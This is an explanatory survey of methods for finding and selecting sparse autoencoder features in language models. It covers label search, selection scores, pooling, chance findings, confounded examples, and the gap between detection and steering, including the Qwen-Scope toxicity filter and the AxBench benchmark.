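| Dictionary | Of the top 10 | Of the top 100 | Of the top 1,000 | Ranks | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 20 | 60 | 1, 2, 3 | 2.00 |
| B | 3 | 30 | 100 | 2, 1, 2 | 1.67 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 120 | 3, 3, 1 | 2.33 |

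ConceptViz would recommend B, although A has half of the ten closest matches. B makes sense for exploring a topic, but someone who needs one good feature might do better to start with A.

In one of Li and colleagues' demonstrations, an expert typed "plant" and accepted a longer query about cultivation and agriculture. The best matches were mostly in early layers, so the expert opened the dictionary for layer 4 and chose feature 983, labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics". The comparison in the fourth step included a passage that activated the feature strongly but used "plant" to mean a factory, which didn't fit the label. The longer query had made the user's meaning clear, but the feature still responded to both senses of the word. When the model continued a sentence about a beautiful garden, steering at a higher strength produced more text about plants, and suppressing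 the feature moved the text away from them. Because that prompt was already about a garden, someone who had only tried steering would probably have missed the feature's response to the factory sense.

In a second demonstration, the expert looked for a superhero feature. Feature 6610 at layer 11 had a fitting label and fired on superhero names. The expert then found three other features that fired on "Superman" and "Batman". One had no clear pattern in its strongest examples. Another, feature 9638, also fired on entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter, but not on Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. The expert couldn't have distinguished 9638 from 6610 with a prompt that contained only superhero names.

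Li and colleagues also ran a user study of ConceptViz with 12 computer science students who already knew something about SAEs. After 20 minutes of training, the students had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a topic of their own. They then rated ten statements about the system from 1 to 5. The averages ranged from 4.33, for how easy it was to learn, to 4.67, for the workflow and for willingness to use it again. One student said that steering sometimes took several attempts to produce anything useful. The students liked ConceptViz, but the study didn't compare it with another tool, and the published results don't include how often the students found the right feature.

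### The base-rate problem

A label search covers so many irrelevant features that even a low error rate can fill the results with mistakes. Suppose a hypothetical dictionary has 262,144 features, 50 of which are relevant to the task, and the search matches half of the relevant features and 0.1% of the others. It would return 25 relevant features and about 262 irrelevant ones.

- True matches: 50 × 0.5 = 25
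- Mistaken matches: 262,094 × 0.001 ≈ 262
- Share of matches that are relevant: 25 / 287 ≈ 9%

So about ten out of eleven results are wrong, even though the search rejects 99.9% of irrelevant features. It also misses the other 25 relevant features, and checking the results won't recover them.

The search is still very useful because it cuts 262,144 features to 287 and raises the share of relevant ones from about one in 5,200 to one in 11. At a minute per feature, reviewing the list takes less than five hours, compared with more than two years of full-time work for the whole dictionary. But if the user picks one of the 287 based on its label alone, the choice will probably be wrong.

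Further tests can fix this if they are independent of the label and of each other. Suppose a test on new text passes 90% of the relevant features and 10% of the others. About 22 relevant and 26 irrelevant features remain, so slightly under half are relevant. A second such test leaves about 20 relevant and three irrelevant features, which raises the relevant share to 88%.

The result depends on how many labels are usable and how many features are searched. In Meng and colleagues' audit, only 11.5% of features had both a clear pattern and an accurate label. If the same share of the 50 relevant features had usable labels, there would be about six true matches among 268. At an error rate of 0.1%, searching the 50 million features on Neuronpedia would give about 50,000 mistaken matches, so it helps to choose a model and layer first.

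### Labels of features chosen by other means

Choosing features without using labels, and then reading their labels, can show what a label search would miss. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* describes such a test, in which Gemma 3 27B scored 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The researchers recorded which features fired on the last token before the score and kept those that fired disproportionately on summaries that experts had rated high or low. This rule chose 140 features at layer 53, but only about 13 when the researchers shuffled the expert ratings, so most of the 140 are unlikely to be due to chance.

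Few of their 113 labels on Neuronpedia concerned evaluation.

| Subject of the label | Features |
|---|---|
| Numbers or quantities | 36 |
| Code or markup | 21 |
| Greetings or conversational openers | 6 |
| Other topics, mostly unrelated to judging text | 50 |
| No label | 27 |

The researchers also searched the labels for keywords related to the four criteria. Only 13% of the labels matched, counting a feature once for each criterion it tracked, and most of those matches were accidental. For example, "code structure delimiters" matched "structure", and "statement of fact" matched "fact". Only a few labels were clearly relevant, such as "errors and mistakes" and "writing style, tone, and polish".

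The features were still useful. The researchers trained a simple classifier on them to predict expert ratings of new summaries, and measured agreement with the experts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For coherence, agreement was 0.68 for the classifier and 0.50 for the judge's own scores. For fluency, it was 0.56 and −0.42. Some articles had summaries in both the training and test sets, which may have helped the classifier. But a classifier that used only surface properties, such as length and punctuation, never scored above 0.14.

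Wrong labels could explain part of the mismatch. Another cause, according to the researchers, is that a label describes what activates a feature in general web text, not its role in a particular task. The model was about to write a number from 1 to 5, so features for numbers would be active, and which of them fired could depend on the score it was about to give. Even a correctly labelled "three" feature can therefore help predict summary quality. A similar check on Qwen 3.5 at layer 31, further from the output, found fewer labels about numbers (9% compared with 26%) but just as few about evaluation. The model and the layer both changed, so the comparison can't show which caused the difference.

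*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) gives one example where searching labels would fail and one where it would probably work. Tatsat and Shater trained classifiers on SAE features to predict whether an AI agent needed an external tool for its next step, and how risky its next tool call would be. For the first task, the leading features had labels about numbers, punctuation and formal language, which nobody would find by searching for "tool use". For the second, all five leading Gemma features they list had labels about passwords, logins or accounts, so a search for "authentication" would probably have found them. This match is less surprising because Tatsat and Shater used keywords to assign the risk levels and counted authentication as high risk. Still, the contrast makes sense, because passwords are a topic that appears in the text, while the need for a tool depends on the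 situation and may never be mentioned.

Labels did somewhat better in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, which used 13,530 passages from 18 genres to look for features whose activation rose with how story-like a passage was. The paper found 4,435 such features across GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. It sorted them into three categories by whether their activation correlated most strongly with the passages' ratings for agency (characters who act and feel), event sequencing or world building.

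A classifier was then trained on labels from two of the models to predict a feature's category from its label alone, and tested on the third model. Its macro-F1, an average over the three categories that balances missed features against false matches, was 0.53 to 0.58, compared with 0.33 for guessing. Some words were informative. "Physical" appeared in 19% of the world-building labels but only 2% of the agency ones, and "personal" in 18% of the agency labels but 4% of the world-building ones. But three Gemma features from three different categories had almost identical labels about punctuation at the ends of sentences, which gave the classifier little basis for telling them apart.

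This was easier than searching a dictionary, because every feature was already known to track narrative. In Gemma, such features made up only 0.6% of the total. Just 10% of the labels contained the word "narrative", so a keyword search for it would have missed the other features, including one labelled "punctuation and sentence endings" whose activation had a correlation of 0.86 with how story-like the text was.

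The features with unpromising labels may still have been relevant. When the researchers switched off all the narrative features in Llama, its stories became less story-like. Three of the researchers compared 90 pairs of stories without knowing which was which. One story in each pair was written with the narrative features off, and the other with the same number of random features off. In 78 pairs, the majority preferred the story written with random features off. This shows that the narrative features matter as a group, but not that the punctuation feature matters. The three categories were hard to separate, because in both Gemma and Llama, switching off the agency features reduced event sequencing more than switching off the event features did.

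### When a label counts as evidence

How much information a label adds depends on how the user found the feature. A label search returns features whose labels seem to fit, so reading the label again adds almost nothing. If the user found the feature by trying prompts, a fitting label is new information.

Suppose a prompt search gives 40 features, of which ten are relevant (these numbers are also invented). As before, half of the relevant features have recognisable labels. Features that fire on the same prompt often have related labels, so suppose also that 5% of the irrelevant features have labels that seem to fit, fifty times the rate in the earlier example. The user would expect five true matches and 1.5 mistaken ones, so about 77% of the features with fitting labels would be relevant. In the earlier example, where the search covered the whole dictionary, only 9% were.

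When it is easy to write text that contains the concept, it makes sense to start with prompts and use labels to sort the results. If examples are hard to write, the user can start with labels and test the matching features on new text.

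## Ranking features by how they fire on labelled examples

Someone with labelled examples can rank every feature in a dictionary without relying on feature descriptions. They need contrastive examples, which consist of a set of texts with the target concept (the positive texts) and a set without it (the negative texts). They run both sets through the model and the SAE, compute a selection score for each feature from how it fires on the two sets, and keep the highest-scoring features.

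### The usual selection scores

Every score starts from a number aᵢ(x) for how strongly feature i fires on text x. The simplest score is the difference in mean activation:

Δaᵢ = (mean of aᵢ over positive texts) − (mean of aᵢ over negative texts)

*Right Token, Right Time* (2026) uses this score to pick the features for a steering direction. The score favours features whose activations are generally large. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by dividing Δaᵢ by the feature's standard deviation within the two sets, which gives Cohen's d.

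A second group of scores ignores strength and counts how often a feature fires:

Δfᵢ = (share of positive texts on which i fires) − (share of negative texts on which i fires)

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use a variant for paired examples in *SAIF*. To find features that represent an instruction, such as one to translate a sentence into French, they ran 800 prompts with and without the instruction. A feature's score is the share of pairs in which it fires with the instruction but not without it. The score ignores pairs in which the opposite happens, so a feature that switches on in 30% of pairs and off in another 30% scores 0.3, even though its frequency difference is zero.

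Steering Target Atoms (STA), which Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) present in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, keeps a feature only if Δaᵢ and Δfᵢ both reach a threshold. Wang and colleagues set each threshold so that the top 35% of features reached it in their main experiments, and the top 4% in another experiment.

SpARE, from Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, ranks features by mutual information. This measures how much a feature's activation Zᵢ reduces uncertainty about the class Y:

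I(Zᵢ; Y) = Σ P(z, y) log₂ [ P(z, y) / (P(z) P(y)) ], summed over the values of z and y

Mutual information is 0 if a feature's activation is unrelated to the class. It is 1 bit if the activation always reveals the class and the two classes are equally common. Mutual information doesn't show which class a feature belongs to, so Zhao and colleagues then check the sign of Δaᵢ. They select features from the top of the ranking until these account for a chosen percentage of the total mutual information in the dictionary, so the number of features isn't fixed in advance. Their method needed at least 128 examples to work well.

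If one records only whether the feature fires, the formula becomes much simpler. For equally common classes, Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, gives it as

I = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where p and q are the feature's firing frequencies on the positive and negative texts, and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Sparse probing scores all the features together. It trains a linear classifier on the feature activations, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which minimises

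(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−y (b + β · a(x)))) + λ Σ |βᵢ|

Here y is +1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones, n is the number of texts, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each feature's score is the size of its weight βᵢ. The other scores would rank two features that fire on the same texts equally, but the classifier may give one of them all the weight. This helps a user who wants a short list without duplicates, but a user who wants every feature related to a concept may miss some.

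### How the scores can disagree

Suppose there are ten positive texts, ten negative texts and four features. All the numbers are invented.

| Feature | On positive texts | On negative texts | Δa | Δf | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fires on 9, at 2 | fires on 1, at 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| B | fires on 3, at 20 | never fires | 6.0 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| C | fires on 10, at 12 | fires on 10, at 7 | 5.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
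| D | fires on 1, at 2 | fires on 9, at 2 | −1.6 | −0.8 | 0.53 |

B ranks first by mean activation, A by firing frequency, and C by mutual information. STA with thresholds of 1 for Δa and 0.25 for Δf would keep A and B. A would rank above B by Cohen's d (2.5 against 0.9) because B's activations vary so much.

The best choice depends on how the user will apply the feature. A filter that flags every text on which A fires would catch nine of the ten positive texts and wrongly flag one negative text. The same filter using B would flag no negative texts but would miss seven positive ones. C fires on every text, but a cutoff between 7 and 12 separates the two sets perfectly. D firing is a good sign that the concept is absent.

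*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compared four of the scores on three steering tasks. The tasks were to make the model answer from a chosen source when a passage contradicted its memory, to change the sentiment of its text, and to make its text less toxic. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Score | Llama 2 7B: conflict | Llama 2 7B: sentiment | Llama 2 7B: toxicity | Gemma 2 2B: conflict | Gemma 2 2B: sentiment | Gemma 2 2B: toxicity |
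|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 68.5 | 59.7 | 80.8 | 58.5 | 46.9 | 73.8 |
| SAIF | 68.9 | 47.4 | 73.1 | 58.9 | 47.6 | 72.9 |
| STA | 70.0 | 45.1 | 72.3 | 58.9 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| SpARE | 69.7 | 65.6 | 76.6 | 59.8 | 44.4 | 71.3 |

No score was best on every task. SpARE led by six points on sentiment with Llama but came last on the same task with Gemma. The differences on the conflict task were smaller than the variation between runs.

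The order within a ranking was also unreliable. With Gemma, Liu and colleagues kept the 50 features with the highest scores and drew another 50 at random from ranks 51 to 150. In 32 such draws, some of the mixtures steered better than the top 100. They attribute this partly to related features having very different scores, so they add the neighbours of high-scoring features to the selection. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that scores computed from activations don't in general determine the effect of changing a feature, which may be a more basic reason.

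### Pooling over tokens

An SAE gives an activation for every token, so the user has to combine, or pool, these into one number per text. The pooling method can change which of two features ranks higher. Suppose a text has 100 tokens. Feature E fires at 10 on one token in the middle, as a feature for a particular insult might. Feature F fires at 0.5 on every token, as a feature for an angry tone might.

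| Pooling | Feature E | Feature F |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 10 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 10 | 50 |
| Last token only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fires anywhere (1 for yes) | 1 | 1 |

A feature's maximum activation across tokens suits a concept that a single word can express, while the mean is better for one that runs through the whole text. Wang and colleagues average over only the tokens of the model's answer, leaving out the question. Zhao and colleagues use only the last token of the prompt, because the model predicts the first word of its answer from that token. Using the last token makes sense for a decision the model is about to make, but it would miss an insult earlier in a comment.

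In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of pooling Gemma Scope features to detect harmful prompts, toxic comments and jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety training). One method summed each feature's activations over the text, then replaced the sum with 1 if it was above 1 and with 0 otherwise. This worked about as well as the best version that kept only the 20 or 50 strongest features on each token, and it took less computation. So on these tasks, ignoring how strongly a feature fires seems to do little harm. However, the classifiers used the whole dictionary, so the result may not hold when picking only five features.

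Pooling also makes scores sensitive to text length. A sum grows with the number of tokens, and a longer text gives a feature more chances to fire. If a feature fires on 1% of tokens at random, it fires at least once in 39% of 50-token texts and in 87% of 200-token texts. If the positive texts had 200 tokens and the negative texts had 50, this feature would have a frequency difference of 0.47 despite being unrelated to the concept.

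### Qwen-Scope's toxicity classifier

In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen team built a complete classifier from one of these scores. The texts came from a public dataset of toxic and clean examples in 13 languages, and the features came from the dictionaries for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. For each language, the team used 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts to find the features, and another 500 of each to test the classifier. The method has four steps.

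1. Run each text through the model and the SAE at one layer, and record which features fire on at least one token.
2. For each feature, subtract the share of clean texts on which it fires from the share of toxic texts on which it fires. This is Δf, which the team calls the frequency gap.
3. Keep the K features with the largest gaps. The team tried K = 1, 2, 5 and 10.
4. Call a new text toxic if any of the K features fires on any token.

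The fourth step is an OR rule, which flags a text as toxic if any of the K selected features fires. It has no weights to train, and a moderator can trace each decision to a feature and a token. Adding a feature can only change a verdict from "clean" to "toxic", so it catches more toxic texts but also raises more false alarms. Ten features that each fired on a different 2% of clean texts would together flag 20% of them. In the English tests, using more than a few features brought little improvement.

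The team measured performance with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

In English, the best F1 was above 0.90 for both models. A classifier that caught 450 of the 500 toxic texts and wrongly flagged 50 clean ones would score 0.90, and one that flagged every text would score 0.67. Half of the test texts are toxic, a far higher share than on most websites. If one comment in a hundred were toxic and the first classifier kept the same error rates, only about 8% of the comments it flagged would be toxic.

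The best layers for English were in the middle or later part of the model. To find a good layer without testing them all, the team picks the layer with the largest frequency gap. In the four languages the team plots for each model (English, Russian, French and Chinese), this was usually the best layer or close to it. The headline result comes from the layer that did best on the test texts, which makes the classifier look better than it is. But this effect must be small if a rule that doesn't use the test texts does almost as well.

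To extend this idea to several layers, the team ranked layers by their largest gap, took the best feature from each of the top few, and applied the OR rule to those features. This helped most in languages where no single layer worked well.

English features transferred well to Russian and French, less well to Arabic and Chinese, and especially badly to Amharic. Transfer was better and more stable in the larger model. When the team searched for features separately in each language, European languages shared more of their top ten features than distant languages did, particularly in the middle layers. Gallifant and colleagues used data from the same source in five languages, and their classifiers also did best when the training and test languages matched. A user who needs a filter for Amharic should therefore collect Amharic examples.

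Ranking features this way may not require many labelled examples. With 10% of the discovery data, or about 200 toxic and 200 clean texts, the classifiers kept about 99% of their performance, averaged over the 13 languages. So few are enough because the sampling error is already small. If a feature fires on 90% of toxic texts and 10% of clean ones, 200 of each are enough to measure its gap of 0.8 to within about 0.06.

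The Qwen team presents this as a reason to use SAE features instead of training a classifier, but its toxicity experiments don't include a trained probe. The 99% is relative to the same method with more data. A linear probe might also do well with 400 texts. The experiments therefore show that a few features can make a good English toxicity filter, but not that this filter is better than a probe.

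### Features that win by chance

With so many features to choose from, some will separate a small set of examples by luck. Suppose each of 65,536 features fired independently on half of all texts, whatever the texts were about. With eight positive and eight negative examples, the chance that a given feature fires on all the positive ones and none of the negative ones is

(½)⁸ × (½)⁸ = 1/65,536

On average, one feature per layer would separate the examples perfectly despite being unrelated to the concept, so a search through all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B would find about 36 such features. Adding two examples to each set would cut the average per layer to 1/16.

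Real features differ from this in two ways. First, most fire on far fewer than half of all texts. A feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens fires in about 5% of texts that are 50 tokens long. If all 65,536 features fired this rarely, a perfect separator would appear by chance in only about one in 600,000 such dictionaries. But about 250 features would fire on at least three of the eight positive texts and none of the negative ones by chance. These features could easily fill a list of the top 20 by frequency difference. The problem is worse with long texts, because even a feature that fires on few tokens then fires in a large share of texts.

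Second, real features don't fire independently of each other. Several may respond to the same topic or word, so features that rank highly by chance tend to come in groups. Five related features at the top of a ranking are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, since one coincidence may have put all five there.

Larger example sets reduce the problem quickly. For 65,536 unrelated features that each fire on half of all texts, the largest gap in firing frequency due to chance would be about 0.2 with 200 texts of each kind and 0.07 with 2,000. A single feature needs a gap of about 0.8 to reach an F1 of 0.90 on a balanced test, so chance can't explain the toxicity classifier's English results.

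The simplest protection is to test the selected features on texts that were not used to select them. A feature that ranked highly only by luck does no better than guessing on these new texts. The test is valid only if the user also chooses the layer, the number of features and any cutoff before looking at the new texts. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts to select features and kept 1,755 others for every later measurement.

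A statistical correction can also account for the number of features tested. The strictest common one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual significance level of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives about 0.00000076 for 65,536 features. No feature can meet this threshold with only eight positive and eight negative texts. If a feature fires on eight of the 16 texts at random, the chance that they are exactly the eight positive ones is one in 12,870, or about 0.00008. Even a feature that fires on every positive text and no negative ones needs at least 12 texts of each kind to pass.

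Users who can accept a few false finds often control the false discovery rate instead, the expected share of selected features that are there by chance. Guo and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the features from lowest to highest p-value (the probability of a result at least that strong by chance). It finds the largest rank r at which the p-value is at most q × r / M, where q is the tolerated rate and M is the number of features, and keeps every feature up to that rank. Users can also check the selection by shuffling the examples' labels and repeating it, as the researchers did in the study of news summaries.

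Enkhbayar controls the false discovery rate with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features. Each copy has the same correlations with the other features as the original but carries no extra information about the class. A sparse probe is trained on the originals and copies together, and each feature's score is the size of its own weight minus that of its copy:

Wᵢ = |βᵢ| − |β̃ᵢ|

An irrelevant feature is as likely to do worse than its copy as to do better. The method therefore uses the number of features with strongly negative scores to estimate how many strongly positive scores are due to chance, and sets its cutoff based on that estimate.

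Enkhbayar applied this to 4,096 film-review sentences and a dictionary for Pythia-70M, with a target rate of 10%. The method kept 129 of 512 features, of which about 13 or fewer should be false positives. But this guarantee depends on approximating the activations with a normal distribution, and SAE activations are mostly zero. The method also couldn't handle the full dictionary of 32,768 features, so Enkhbayar first cut it to the 512 with the highest average activation. That step may discard rare features that fire only on the concept. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of the 512 features are noise or spurious correlations, but a relevant feature can also fail the test if other features carry the same information.

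### Confounded example sets

Held-out data and corrections for chance don't help if the two sets of texts differ in something other than the concept. Suppose all the toxic examples come from a gaming forum and all the clean ones from an encyclopedia. A feature for video games would separate the two sets well, pass every correction, and do as well on held-out texts from the same sources. It would fail only on text from elsewhere. Besides topic, common confounds include length, language and format.

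Ma and colleagues found many such features when they looked for ones that represent reasoning. Their positive texts were worked solutions and answers with written-out reasoning, and their negative texts were general text from the Pile. They cut every text to 64 tokens, so length couldn't separate the two sets, but topic and style still could. They used maximum activation and Cohen's d to select the top 100 features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. The average d of the top 100 ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 in the main experiments, which used Gemma 3 chat models and a reasoning model; these are medium to large effects by the usual conventions.

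They then tested whether particular words were enough to activate the features. For each feature, they found the tokens and short phrases that activated it most strongly in the reasoning texts and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features in each combination fired significantly more as a result, counting effects as small as d = 0.2. In the main experiments, 23–66% of features showed a large effect (d ≥ 0.8).

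Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro examine 248 of the features that passed this test. For each one, it guessed what the feature detected, then had up to ten rounds to write text without reasoning that activated the feature and to paraphrase reasoning so that the feature no longer fired. None of the 248 met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

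These criteria are strict, and many features good enough for a filter would probably also fail if a capable model had ten rounds to find exceptions. The researchers also say their results don't rule out reasoning information spread over many features. But the word-insertion test alone shows that a high selection score can come from style. Ma and colleagues suggest one reason, based on a simplified mathematical model in which a sparsity penalty preserves a cue that is the same in every example, such as the word "wait", and suppresses content that varies between examples.

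The best way to rule out unrelated differences between the labelled sets is to build pairs of texts that differ only in the concept. Wang and colleagues compare a safe and an unsafe answer to the same question, so the question's topic can't separate the two sets. Zhao and colleagues use only prompts in which a passage contradicts what the model learned in training, so both sets have the same format. They then sort the prompts by which of the two sources the model used for its answer.

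Pairs can still contain confounds. When He and colleagues built their pairs with a single wording of an instruction, the resulting direction barely worked for other wordings. They therefore wrote six versions of each instruction, including some in other languages, so that features specific to one phrasing would score lower. But every version of a translation instruction still mentions translation. One feature they found, at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, responds to talk of languages and translation in general, even where nobody has asked for a translation. It fires on "translated from Russian" and on a sentence about changing a games console's language settings.

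If pairs aren't available, users can group their examples by likely confounds and compare them only within each group. Guo and colleagues grouped prompts by task, correct answer and length in tokens. They calculated that without this grouping, a typical probe would mostly have measured differences in answer and length.

The toxicity classifier in *Qwen-Scope* compares toxic and clean texts in the same language, so language is not a confound. Its success in Russian and French suggests that the English features respond to more than English swear words. Someone building a similar filter could test it on harder clean texts, such as friendly messages that contain swearing or polite comments about the groups that insults often target. If the selected features fire on those as often as on toxic comments, they respond to the vocabulary or the subject instead of the toxicity.

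## Features that detect a concept and features that change the output

A high selection score shows that a feature detects a concept. People often use the same scores to choose features for steering, but the chosen features often fail to change the output as expected, because the scores come from texts on which nobody changed the feature. For example, a feature that fires on toxic text may not make the model's output more toxic when amplified or less toxic when removed.

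### Why firing doesn't imply causing

Guo and colleagues illustrate the problem with an activation made up of two numbers that are always equal in natural text, in a model whose output depends only on the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, so a score based on natural text would rank it at the top. But adding something to the first number alone doesn't change the output. More text wouldn't reveal this, because the two numbers would still never differ.

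Their general proof works the same way. Natural text shows how the output varies, but only along the directions in which activations naturally vary. Two models could agree on every natural activation and still respond differently to an edit that moves activations in other directions. A score computed from natural text therefore can't determine the size or even the sign of such an edit's effect.

In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method had selected 39 features for this kind of prompt. Removing the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this edit to the activations was only about a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues chose the example for its clear contrast, so it isn't typical.

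A feature can also have little effect because other features carry the same information. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Some SAE features fired strongly for one name. Munigety measured their effect in logits, the raw scores a model gives tokens before converting them to probabilities. Before any features were removed, the right name's logit was on average 3.73 higher than the wrong name's. Removing one name feature reduced this gap by 0.7, and with fifteen removed at once, the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts.

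The more selective features also tended to have less effect on the output (a correlation of −0.56), though this result covers only a few features in one small model. When Munigety changed the names or wording in the prompts, the features' effects weakened considerably, even where they kept firing as before. A feature that still detects its concept in new text may therefore fail to control the output.

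### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure the two roles separately. Both of their scores start from L, the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction promotes most, which they compute in the same way as the token lists on Neuronpedia. The input score compares this list with the tokens on which the feature fires:

S_in = (number of tokens in T that are also in L) / (number of tokens in T)

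T contains the most strongly activating token from each of 20 to 100 texts. A score of 0.8 means that the feature also promotes 80% of these tokens.

The output score requires an intervention. Arad and colleagues run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raise the feature's activation by ten times the highest activation of any feature on that prompt. They then look for the token from L that the model now ranks highest, and compute

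P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

S_out = P with steering − P without steering

Here r is the token's rank among all next tokens, p is its probability, and |V| is the vocabulary size. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even a rank of 1,000 leaves the first factor at 0.996, and in practice the score is close to p. On a neutral prompt, p is almost zero without steering, so a single steered run is enough.

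Feature 9508 at layer 8 fires on "primary" and also promotes "primary", with an input score of 0.822, but its output score is only 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues steered with it as the model continued "She saw a", low and medium strengths had no useful effect, and a high strength made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature apparently records that the word has just appeared, and the model then predicts what usually follows it.

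Feature 8827 at layer 22 promotes "hair", with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. At the best strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. At a higher strength, it wrote "hair" over and over, so even a suitable feature works only within a limited range of strengths.

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B to see how the scores vary with depth. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in between usually scored low on both.

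Few features scored high on both measures, and those that did often promoted a word associated with the concept rather than the concept itself. For example, one feature's top token was "contact", but it made the model write about "lenses", so it would mislead a user looking for a feature about getting in touch with people.

A low output score doesn't prove that a feature is useless for control. The score counts only 20 particular tokens, so it suits a concept like "hair" much better than a formal tone or a tendency to refuse requests.

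Arad and colleagues first tested the output score using the same token lists. They generated 50 short texts per feature and counted how many of the feature's promoted tokens appeared. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no difference. Choosing only later layers raised the average to about 0.8, so depth accounts for part of the improvement. The test is partly circular, since a feature that makes its promoted tokens likely after one prompt will probably do so after others. Checking whether those tokens match the concept a user has in mind requires a different test.

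### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AxBench*, a benchmark that compares SAE features with other ways of controlling a model. As concepts, they used 500 feature labels from Neuronpedia for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, the SAE method used the feature with that label. Most of the other methods learned from 144 synthetic examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept.

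The chat versions of the models then answered ten ordinary instructions per concept, at 14 strengths for the steering methods. A language model judged each answer and gave it 0, 1 or 2 for each of three things: whether it included the concept (c), whether it was related to the instruction (i), and whether it was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any mark makes the overall score zero, so an answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question scores zero. Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each concept using half of the instructions and reported scores on the other half.

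The table gives averages over the four layers. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, trains one direction jointly for detection and steering. Detection scores are AUCs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
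| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen on examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

SAE features did much worse than prompting and fine-tuning, and worse than the difference between average activations. The comparison between the two SAE rows matters more for choosing features. For the second row, Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked the feature that best separated the training examples, which improved detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. Similarly, the linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered less well than either set of SAE features.

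The benchmark tests labels as well as features. If a Neuronpedia label is wrong, the judge checks the output for a concept the feature doesn't represent, and the feature fails even if it steers well towards something else. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their result partly reflects the quality of automatic labels. Bad labels are a less likely explanation for the second SAE row, because those features did detect the concept.

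### Filtering the AxBench features

In reply, Arad and colleagues repeated the steering test on Gemma 2 9B without the features that had low output scores. The table includes some of the original AxBench results for comparison.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
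| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| AxBench: SAE | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| AxBench: ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| AxBench: LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| AxBench: prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The strictest filter raised the mean score from 0.293 to 0.546 (86%) at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 (21%) at layer 31. The two- to threefold gain that Arad and colleagues report compares their filtered features with the published AxBench scores. Much of that difference existed before filtering, especially at layer 31, where their unfiltered score was already 2.8 times the published one. They drew their own sample of instructions and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, and either choice could have raised the scores.

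Arad and colleagues also report that filtered features reach 90.7% of the best method's performance at layer 20. That percentage matches a comparison with LoRA, which scored 0.602. It would be 87% against ReFT-r1 and 51% against prompting. None of these ratios is reliable, because Arad and colleagues didn't rerun the other methods with their own judge and instructions.

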